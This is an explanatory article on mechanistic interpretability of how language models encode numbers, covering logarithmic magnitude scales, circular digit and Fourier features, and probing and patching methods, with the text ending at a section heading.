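# How language models represent numbers internally, and whether the representation stays the same across contexts

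## How a model reads numbers and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text. Given "36 + 59 =", a capable model continues with 95 without using a calculator. The network turns the input text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them layer by layer to produce its output. Those vectors must represent 36 and 59, and later 95. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute, often use arithmetic as a test case because they know the right answer to every sum and can generate as many sums as they like. They want to know what form a model stores a number in, and whether that form stays the same when the number appears in another sentence, in words instead of digits, in program code or in a picture.

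### From text to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The network starts its computation from a vector for each token, called an embedding, rather than from the characters. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) examines Meta's Llama 3 models, which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Ignoring spaces, "36 + 59 =" becomes four tokens in these models (36, +, 59, =). Google's Gemma 2 has one token per digit, so the same text becomes six. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among the families that use one token per digit, and the newer Llama and open-weight GPT models among those with a token for every number of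 up to three digits.

A model's vocabulary doesn't encode how numbers relate to each other. The token for 36 is an entry with an index, and nothing about the entry places it between 35 and 37. If the embeddings have this order, the model learned it during training.

The choice of tokenizer matters most at the output, because a model writes one token per pass through its layers. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. Llama 3 has to produce 578 in one pass, whereas Gemma 2 can only produce the 5 and leaves the other digits to later passes, so the two models learn quite different tasks. For 36 + 59, Llama 3 has to produce 95 at once. Gemma 2 has to produce the 9 first, which requires adding 3, 5 and the carry from 6 + 9. It then runs again on the lengthened text to produce the 5.

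Researchers often prefer models like Llama 3, which have a single token for a number such as 347, because the complete answer is then at one position in the text. Baeumel and colleagues point out that if such a model still separates hundreds, tens and units internally, the tokenizer cannot be the reason.

Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers above 999 into groups of three digits, starting from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model. 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and 12345 becomes 123 and 45, so the token 123 stands for 1,230 in one number and 12,300 in the other. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the splits to start from the right. Experiments on models' inner workings mostly use small numbers, which avoids the problem.

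### The residual stream

After the embedding, the model keeps one running vector at each token position. This is the residual stream. In Gemma 4 12B, a recent Google model, it consists of 3,840 numbers per position and passes through 48 layers. Layers do not replace the vector; they add to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the step for GPT-J, an early open model with six billion parameters, in this way:

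h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the residual stream at position t after layer l, a(t, l) is what the attention part of the layer adds, and m(t, l) is what its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds. (In GPT-J both parts start from the same vector h(t, l−1). In most other models the MLP starts from the vector to which attention has already added its share.)

Attention computes its term from the residual streams at position t and all earlier positions, so it is the only way information moves from one token to another. Information can only move forward, so nothing stored at the token 36 can depend on 59, which comes later in the text. The earliest position that can hold the sum is therefore the token 59. Since the model predicts the answer from the equals sign, information about both operands, or about their sum, has to reach that position. Stolfo and colleagues traced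 its path by experiment.

The MLP has no access to other positions. It transforms what is already there, by means of many small units called neurons. Naganna and colleagues give the usual formula for its output:

m = H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + … , where Hᵢ = σ(x · Kᵢ)

Each neuron i compares the incoming vector x with a fixed pattern Kᵢ. The function σ turns the match into an activation Hᵢ, and the neuron adds its own fixed vector Vᵢ, scaled by Hᵢ, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron could become active whenever the result lies in the nineties and add a vector that makes those answers more likely.

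Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later one cancels it. Many kinds of information therefore share the same few thousand numbers, which they can do by occupying different directions. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, describes layers that write a feature into a small subspace (a handful of directions) that later layers read.

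The model normalises the final vector at the equals sign and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score is the most likely continuation. The directions that these scores depend on are called the readout directions.

### Probes and the logit lens

Suppose a researcher has collected the residual stream vector h at the equals sign, at one layer, for a thousand different sums. A linear probe is a direction w and an offset b, fitted so that w · h + b is close to the known result of each sum. If the probe also works on sums the researcher left out of the fitting, the result can be read from h at that layer. Repeating this at every layer shows where the result becomes readable.

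*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the standard reason for using a simple probe, which is that it can pick up what a state encodes but has little capacity to learn the task itself. Simplicity only partly prevents the probe from doing the task, however. If a state held 36 along one direction and 59 along another, a linear probe could get 95 by summing the two directions, even though the model had not added the numbers.

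A probe that fails is hard to interpret too, because it may simply have the wrong shape. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and tried to read, at the equals sign, the first digit of the answer it was about to write. A probe with one direction did badly at all 26 layers. They then tried a circular probe, which takes two directions and converts the angle between the two readings into a digit:

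θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π

This reached about 92% in the last layers, as did a logistic classifier, which is also linear but has a separate direction for each of the ten digits. The model therefore did encode the digit, but not along a single axis.

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, requires no fitting. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If the token 95 already has the top score two thirds of the way up Llama 3, the state at that layer points to the answer along the same directions the model uses to score its output tokens. A probe cannot establish that, because its directions come from the researcher's fitting.

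The logit lens misses everything that lies outside the readout directions or that later layers have yet to convert into them. In Gemma 2, it can show only a preference for the next digit, never the whole number 95. The omission can be large, and Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Readout* that Gemma 4 also represents the number in directions that the digit scores do not depend on. Failing to find an answer with the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that the model has not yet worked it out.

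### Activation patching

Unlike probes and the logit lens, activation patching changes the model's computation. The researcher runs the model on a donor input, such as "23 + 41 =", and stores part of its internal state. The researcher then runs the model on the base input, such as "36 + 59 =", and replaces the same part of its state with the stored one. If the answer moves from 95 towards 64, that part carries information the answer depends on.

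Stolfo and colleagues patched the output of one attention or MLP module at one position at a time and measured the shift in probability. For this pair of sums their measure would be

effect = ½ [ (P′(64) − P(64)) / P(64) + (P(95) − P′(95)) / P′(95) ]

where P is the probability in the ordinary base run and P′ the probability after the patch. The first fraction is the relative gain of the donor's answer. The second is the loss of the original answer, relative to what remains of it.

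A patched component with a large effect might hold the operands, from which later layers still have to compute 64, or the finished result. Stolfo and colleagues distinguished the two cases by choosing pairs of problems with equal results, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that holds only the result should then change nothing, while swapping one that holds operands can still disturb the answer.

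It also matters where the patch is made. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, as one would expect, copying the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect on the answer as exchanging the entire input. A patch there is guaranteed to succeed, so its success doesn't show where the number came from. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that a patch elsewhere can fail even when the patched part does carry the number, because the model may hold the same information in a second place or have backup components that become active after an intervention.

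### Learned causal subspaces

Copying the whole residual stream at a position moves everything in it, the number along with whatever else the donor run had stored there. To find the number alone, researchers look for a causal subspace, a small set of directions in which a swap between two inputs also swaps the answers. The usual method is distributed alignment search, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Its central step, in the notation of Juan and colleagues, is the interchange

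h' = h_b + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh_b)

The vector h_b is the residual stream of the base run, and h_d is that of the donor run. R is a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the subspace. Multiplying a state by Rᵀ gives its coordinates in the subspace, which are k numbers instead of several thousand. The bracket is the donor's coordinates minus the base's. Multiplying by R turns this difference back into a full-length vector. Adding that vector to h_b gives the base state the donor's coordinates in the subspace and leaves its components at right angles to the subspace unchanged. For example, if the stream had only three numbers and R picked out the first, a base state (95, 2, 7) and a donor state (64, 1, 3) would give (64, 2, 7).

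In a real model, nobody knows R beforehand, so the researcher freezes the model's weights and adjusts R by gradient descent until the patched base run gives the donor's answer as often as possible. The share of swaps that succeed on test inputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers have to search over directions because a single coordinate of the stream may not correspond to any variable. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that computes "A and B" using two hidden neurons, whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. In their example, only B is true in the base input, and both A and B are true in the donor input, so transferring A from the donor should make the answer true. Replacing the first neuron's value with the donor's gives an output of −0.26, which counts as false, because A is spread over both neurons. Rotating the hidden state back by 20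 degrees and then replacing the first coordinate gives 0.08, which counts as true.

But a search powerful enough to find hidden variables can also appear to find variables that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues describe how this can happen when two inputs differ along one direction that no later layer depends on, and a second direction can change the output but is the same for both inputs. In a normal run, neither direction carries the difference between the inputs to the output. Patching along the diagonal between them, however, uses the difference along the first direction to shift the state along the second, which changes the answer. They found such cases inside MLP layers, in tasks about names and facts, and they argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

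Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the more general worry that patching a learned subspace often changes the output more than patching the whole state, even though the whole state contains the subspace. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as exchanging the entire input. Most of this excess disappeared when they searched for a subspace that matched the effect the network itself produces, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. A high success rate for a learned subspace therefore shows that the subspace is good for steering the answer, but not how much of the model's own computation runs through it. The natural comparison for judging that is a whole-state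 patch at the same place.

### Readable and used

There are clear cases in which a number can be read from a vector but the model doesn't use it. Papers on arithmetic nevertheless move rather easily from the claim that a number can be read to the claim that the model uses it.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct answer on a set of sums, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. The probes were right more than 90% of the time, so they could not have been simply copying the model's answers. The operands were already readable at layer 5, so a probe that added them itself should have succeeded well before the deep layers, where the correct result first became readable. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe cleans up but the model fails to turn into output.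 *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for a task with competing variables. On trials where the model gave a wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with roughly 2% for guessing.

Only an intervention can support the claim that a model uses the information it encodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the sum 36 + 59. They had identified features, patterns of internal activity, that respond to an operand ending in 6, and they set these to the negative of their normal value. The model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, so the model does use what those features encode. It looked as if the model had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By that logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced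 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91.

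## Encoding how large a number is

The simplest way to store a number would be as a position on a scale. A magnitude encoding is a direction w in the residual stream along which the vectors for different numbers are ordered by the numbers' size. If h is the vector for a number, the reading w · h increases from 36 to 59 to 95. The definition fixes only the order, so the reading could rise by the same amount from each number to the next, or by less and less as the numbers grow.

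On a linear scale, the gap from 10 to 20 is as wide as the gap from 510 to 520. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances. With base 2, every doubling takes one unit:

log₂ 20 − log₂ 10 = 1

log₂ 520 − log₂ 510 ≈ 0.028

On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 510 and 520 is about 36 times narrower than the gap between 10 and 20, and moving a whole unit up from 510 means going to 1,020. The residual stream also contains much besides the number, and some of it will disturb any reading. If the disturbance is around 0.1 units, a later layer can easily tell 10 from 20 but has little chance of telling 510 from 520. On a linear scale, the two pairs would be equally easy to tell apart.

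### Reading the value from addition questions

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, wrote 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?" The two operands in each question had the same number of digits, from 2 to 10, with 1,000 questions for each length. At every layer of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral-7B, they fitted linear probes to read each operand at its last digit. Because the operands ranged from 10 to almost ten billion, they trained the probes to predict log₂ of each operand instead of the operand itself. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that a linear probe can read the logarithm, not that the model spaces numbers evenly.

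The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, including the first, though slightly less in the late layers. Length alone could account for much of this correlation. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe given only the number of digits would explain about 99% of the variance in log₂. In the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the probe captured little more than length, giving similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 its predictions followed the actual values closely, and by layer 30 they had become noisy again. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the operands. These did consistently worse, so the vectors must contain more than the length.

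The share of predictions within 1% of the true value, a stricter measure, stayed below 50% at every layer of all three models. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the linear probe's limited flexibility did not cause the imprecision.

Zhu and colleagues then intervened on Mistral-7B as it added four-digit numbers. They took the direction the probe used to read the result and added it to the residual stream at the last token, in layers 14 to 19 at once. This made the model's answer larger in 73% of cases, far more often than their baseline intervention did. They counted any increase as a success. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the answer went from 6455 to 12515. The direction therefore affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that it can be used to set the answer to a chosen value.

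Their patching experiment replaced activations from the question 5678 + 1234 with activations from 9999 + 1234. Mistral-7B's tokenizer splits numbers into one token per digit, and a probe at the last digit can estimate the value of the whole operand. If the addition relied on that value, patching the last digit alone should have changed the operand to 9999 and the answer to 11,233. With the patch at layer 8, the model instead answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. Patching only the first digit gave 10,912, which is 9678 + 1234. Each position contributed its own digit to the sum, even though a probe could estimate the whole number from the last one.

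### A compressed number line

The target a probe is trained to predict can influence the spacing it finds. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the number that each vector belongs to. Their prompts had the form "17=17, 104=104, 992=992, 1003=", and they took the vector at the final equals sign.

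They chose numbers in clusters around the powers of ten and computed the average position of each cluster along the PCA direction. To describe the spacing, they fitted

gap between cluster i and cluster i + 1 ≈ α · βⁱ

On a linear scale, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the gaps are equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means the scale is compressed more than a logarithmic one. For comparison, the analysis was repeated with partial least squares (PLS), which, like a probe, uses the known values to choose its direction.

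| Model | Agreement with numerical order, PCA (1 = perfect) | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every model is much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. With PLS, the same models look less compressed. Mistral-7B even appears to be past linear, but the uncertainty on that figure is about 8, so it means little. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that a supervised method such as PLS can hide the compression, because it looks for whichever direction best fits the target. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception because PCA hardly put its numbers in order, while PLS ordered them well (0.93). The model therefore did encode size, but size wasn't the main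 way in which its vectors differed.

The choice of clusters is a weakness because each power of ten has exactly one more digit than the last, so a direction that encoded only length would also produce equal gaps. AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing random letter strings with as many tokens as the numbers. The PCA direction accounted for 16 to 24% of the variance among the letter strings, compared with 31 to 60% among the numbers. But in Mistral-7B and Pythia it still ordered the letter strings by length with a score of 0.89, not far below the scores for numbers. Length may well account for much of the number line in those two models.

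Length is less likely to dominate when the numbers run only from 1 to 100. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) applied PCA over this range to the language components of models that process both images and text. In the stronger group, which includes Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a logarithmic curve explained 95% of the variance in position, and a straight line explained 73%. Neither fit well in the weaker group, where the numbers were not consistently in order.

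The selection method also affects which single neurons are found. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports neurons that track numerical size in all 17 models it examined, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only those whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number grows. A criterion that allowed for curved relationships also found neurons that respond most to intermediate sizes.

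### Logarithmic overall, almost straight up close

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to settle the question with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the quantity, which would be expected if perception followed a logarithmic scale.

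Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the vectors for each number over the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. This uses the whole vector, with no need to choose a direction first. The distances were then compared with two predictions:

linear: d = a + b · |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: d = a + b · |log n₁ − log n₂|

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the upper half of both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral-7B Instruct. At the best layers of Llama 3, it explained 83 to 88% of the variance, while the linear formula explained 14 to 32%. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, though the fit was looser.

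Cacioli reconciles this with the success of linear probes by pointing out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. On a logarithmic scale, 515 lies only about 0.2% of the gap from the midpoint between 510 and 520, whereas 15 lies 8.5% of the gap from the midpoint between 10 and 20. A linear probe can therefore work well within a narrow range even though the scale as a whole is curved.

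The argument is sound, but the conflict it resolves was smaller than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli writes that Zhu and colleagues found a linear target suits the probes better than a logarithmic one, but they used log₂ in every experiment. A linear readout of the logarithm over nine different lengths is what we would expect from a logarithmic scale.

Cacioli also measured how much of the pattern comes from the number of digits. Log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances, and digit count for 8 to 15%. Several controls suggest that the rest of the pattern isn't a side effect of the text. Restricting the analysis to single-token numbers made almost no difference. Twenty-six nouns, matched to the numbers by the probability the model assigned them, showed no comparable gradient, and the distances between them followed their meanings instead. Shuffling the numbers among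 the sentences showed that the distances depended on the numbers, not the words around them.

These results give little evidence about whether models also encode individual digits. Digit count doesn't identify the digits in a number, since 36 and 59 both have two. From 20 upwards, every number in Cacioli's set ends in zero, so the last digit hardly varies. Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns only if the smooth formulas fitted badly, and so never ran that test. The distances also cannot distinguish a true logarithm from other curves that flatten similarly.

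It is not known why a model would learn a logarithmic scale. One plausible explanation is that the scale suits the numbers in its training text. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that small ones were far more common, roughly in the proportions for which a logarithmic code would be efficient. Testing this explanation would require training models on text with different proportions of small and large numbers.

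The evidence that logarithmic spacing affects behaviour is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Mistral-7B Instruct had the same spacing but did no better than chance when Cacioli asked which of two numbers in digits was larger. In Llama 3, shifting the vector along the magnitude direction at layer 5 moved the answer to comparison questions by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. However, the direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers. A probe that size can fit any target perfectly, so the negative result may only mean that it was the wrong direction for that layer.

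### Jumps where a number gains a digit

On a smooth scale, the steps between neighbouring numbers change gradually. In a second study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli looked for places where the steps change abruptly, testing six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130.

Cacioli found that the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps between 4 and 20, depending on the model. On a purely logarithmic scale, it would be about 1.05 times that average. Around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the corresponding ratio was close to 1. Whether two numbers lay on opposite sides of 10 explained 5 to 27% of the variance in their distance beyond what the logarithm explained. In five of the six models, a fixed extra distance for crossing the boundary described this effect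 better than a stretching of the distances across it.

The effect at 100 was 4 to 13 times as large. Between 70 and 130, the logarithmic scale alone predicted the distances poorly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.44 even at the best layer. Adding a boundary term raised the correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68. In Llama 3, the same kind of scale had reached correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for numbers from 1 to 1,000. Much of that success therefore comes from comparing numbers of very different sizes. Over a short range, something other than a smooth function of size accounts for most of the distance.

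The jumps at 10 and 100 can occur without a change in the number of tokens. In most of these models 9 is one token and 10 is two, but Llama 3 has a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100 and still shows both jumps. Cacioli argues that extra tokens amplify the effect, although Llama 3's jump at 100 is among the largest, which gives little sign of amplification. Llama 3 must have learned from the way numbers occur in text that 99 and 100 belong to different groups. When Cacioli gave the models seventeen invented words and told them the order, a boundary at the same place in the sequence produced only a very small jump.

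These jumps are evidence against the idea that a model stores a number as one point on a smooth scale. The vectors encode the number's length as well as its size. The two are hard to separate in any experiment that includes numbers of different lengths, since a probe trained on such data can use either.

### What a rough size is good for

For some tasks, a rough size is enough. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. Performance dropped most sharply once the larger quantity was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. The models' preferences depended mostly on coarse cues, such as which numeral and which unit was larger, rather than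 on an exact conversion.

Exact addition tolerates no error, but Zhu and colleagues' strict measure counts a reading of 6,912 as correct if it is off by up to 69, a range of well over a hundred whole numbers. On the logarithmic scale, 6,912 and 6,913 are about 0.0002 units apart, while the scale needed for all of their operands is about 30 units long. For ten-digit numbers, the distance between neighbours falls to around a billionth of a unit. Numbers in ordinary text are even harder to read accurately. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), which also tested probes across decimal and scientific notation, found a median error of 19% for numbers in scientific papers. With an error of up to 19%, 95 could be read as any number from 77 to 113.

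A logarithmic scale also makes addition awkward, even if it is precise. Adding the positions of 36 and 59 gives log 36 + log 59 = log 2,124, the position of their product. To get the sum, 95, the model has to do something more complicated than add two vectors. The scale is least helpful for finding the last digit, since it places 95 beside 94 and 96 but far from 5 and 45, which also end in 5.

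## Encoding digits and remainders as positions on circles

When language models get a sum wrong, they often get one digit wrong and the others right, even when this puts the answer further from the correct value than a nearby number would be. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where wrong answers such as 633 or 823 are more likely than 831 or 834. If a model took its answers imprecisely from a magnitude scale, where 833 lies between 832 and 834, it should usually miss by only a little.

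Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with results below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. Llama 3 writes each of these answers as one token, so the pattern can't come from writing digits one at a time. GPT-4o rarely fails on sums this short, so Levy and Geva had it add fifteen numbers, and most of its errors were again multiples of 10.

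They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. If the model represented numbers on an imprecise scale, a difference in the units should be much harder to detect than a difference in the hundreds. The model got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

Some newer models make similar errors. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long rows of identical items. When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases, and the last digit stayed correct throughout the range they tested. Answers that were 100 too low were also common when the model answered in English words (31 of 62 errors) or put spaces between the digits (42 of 58). So the model probably doesn't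 lose the hundred while writing the final answer, though it may lose it in the reasoning text it produces beforehand.

Errors of this kind suggest that models process digits separately. They don't show what form the digits take inside the model.

### A circle for each digit

To find that form, Levy and Geva trained circular probes, the type of probe that Sun and colleagues later applied to Gemma 2. For a digit t in base b, they fitted the probe's two readings to the position

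circle(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. Each digit place has its own probe, so a number up to 2,000 needs four in base 10. The input was the number alone, and the probes used the vector at its last token. Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers, tested them on another 200, and counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this in other bases, including base 2000, where the whole number is a single digit and one circle has to represent all of it.

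| Base | Llama 3 8B, average of layers from 3 up | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral-7B, average of layers from 3 up | Mistral-7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 7 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 2000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The comparison puts small bases at a disadvantage, because a number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2 and all eleven must be right. The probes also almost always failed in base 7, which is a fairer test because it needs at most four digits, like base 10. The tokenizer doesn't explain the preference for base 10 either, since the results are nearly the same for Mistral-7B, which splits numbers into single digits, and Llama 3, which doesn't.

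High accuracy alone doesn't prove that the digits lie on a circle. If the vectors formed ten well-separated clusters, one per digit, a linear map could usually place the clusters around a circle in any order. PCA gives some independent support because it finds the main directions of variation without using the digits. When Levy and Geva averaged the layer 5 vectors of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages formed a circular pattern along the top two of these directions.

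The probes were fitted only on numerals, but they also worked to some extent on English number words. They correctly identified 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty" at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, where accuracy was highest.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles by giving it prompts of the form "375+0=" and changing one digit of the first number in the hidden state at layer 3. Flipping the sign of both coordinates moves a point to the opposite side of the circle, which changes the digit by 5, so 7 becomes 2. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

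The intervention produced exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, typically with the changed digit off by one. An intervention that tried to set the whole number along a linear scale succeeded in less than 1% of cases, and choosing a random number would succeed in 0.1%. The circular directions therefore affect the output, but changing them succeeds far less often than the probe, which is right more than 90% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the number in a second form, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3. They also had to make the reversed coordinates 19 times as large as the originals, the strongest setting at which the model still answered with a number. A change that large may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

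### Several circles, one number

A digit circle is closely related to a more general idea. For a period T, the Fourier feature of a number n is the pair of coordinates

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

The point goes once around the circle every T numbers, so numbers with the same remainder after division by T share a position. The circle with T = 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. Their circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of the Fourier feature with T = 100. The numbers from 30 to 39 share one position on the tens circle, whereas the Fourier feature gives each of them a slightly different position.

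For 37, four periods give these coordinates:

| Period T | Remainder of 37 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

The position of 37 on the circle with period 2 shows only that the number is odd. Its position on the circle with period 5 narrows the last digit to 2 or 7, and it must be 7 because the number is odd. The circle with period 10 gives the same last digit directly. The numbers below 100 that end in 7 are 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97, and the position on the circle with period 100 distinguishes 37 from the others.

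The circle with period 100 gives every number below 100 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If a later layer can read angles only to within 15 degrees, it can't distinguish 37 from the other numbers between 33 and 41. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the same layer can still tell that the last digit is 7. Only 37 in that range ends in 7, so the two circles together give the exact number. Levy and Geva similarly argue that storing digits separately protects against small errors. A 1% error can turn 120 into 121 on a scale of values, but it is too small to change any digit that the model stores separately.

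The four circles are not enough for numbers above 99, because 37, 137 and 237 have the same position on every circle. A circle with a longer period would distinguish them, and so would a rough measure of each number's size.

### Fourier features in pretrained models

Researchers had already found Fourier features in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. There was less reason to expect these features in ordinary addition, where numbers don't wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found them in models pre-trained on general text. Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly.

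Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP module separately to measure how much it adds to the score of every possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Many modules also raised the scores of numbers close to 108. To describe these patterns, they used a discrete Fourier transform, which writes the list of scores as a sum of waves with different periods. Among the short periods, those around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out.

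A wave with a period of 2.5 completes exactly two cycles every 5 numbers, so its value at a whole number depends only on that number's remainder after division by 5.

In the final scores for 15 + 93, the sum of just the five largest waves peaked at the correct answer, 108. The long waves raised the scores of numbers around 108, and the short ones separated 108 from its neighbours.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves (periods above 10.4) or the short waves (periods below 10.4) from the modules' outputs. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 5.9% without the long waves and to 27.1% without the short ones. The two removals also caused different kinds of error. Removing the long waves from the MLPs alone produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the short waves from attention alone produced errors smaller than 6.

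Zhou and colleagues found peaks at similar periods in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples and did not fine-tune. Most of these models' errors were multiples of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), and all of the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the closed models use Fourier features too. But any method that handles digits separately could produce such errors, so the errors alone are weak evidence that a model represents numbers as positions on circles.

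*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) looked for the same coordinates inside a Llama model, using a separate pair of sine and cosine probes for every period from 1 to 150. When the model added two numbers below 200, the probes could read the coordinates of the sum at the final token from about layer 15, especially clearly for periods of 50 and 100.

Zhou and colleagues also found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. A copy of the model that they trained from scratch on addition alone had no such peaks. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs that started with fixed embeddings from the pretrained model. Pretraining on ordinary text had evidently given the embeddings a structure useful for addition.

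### A peak in the spectrum is not enough

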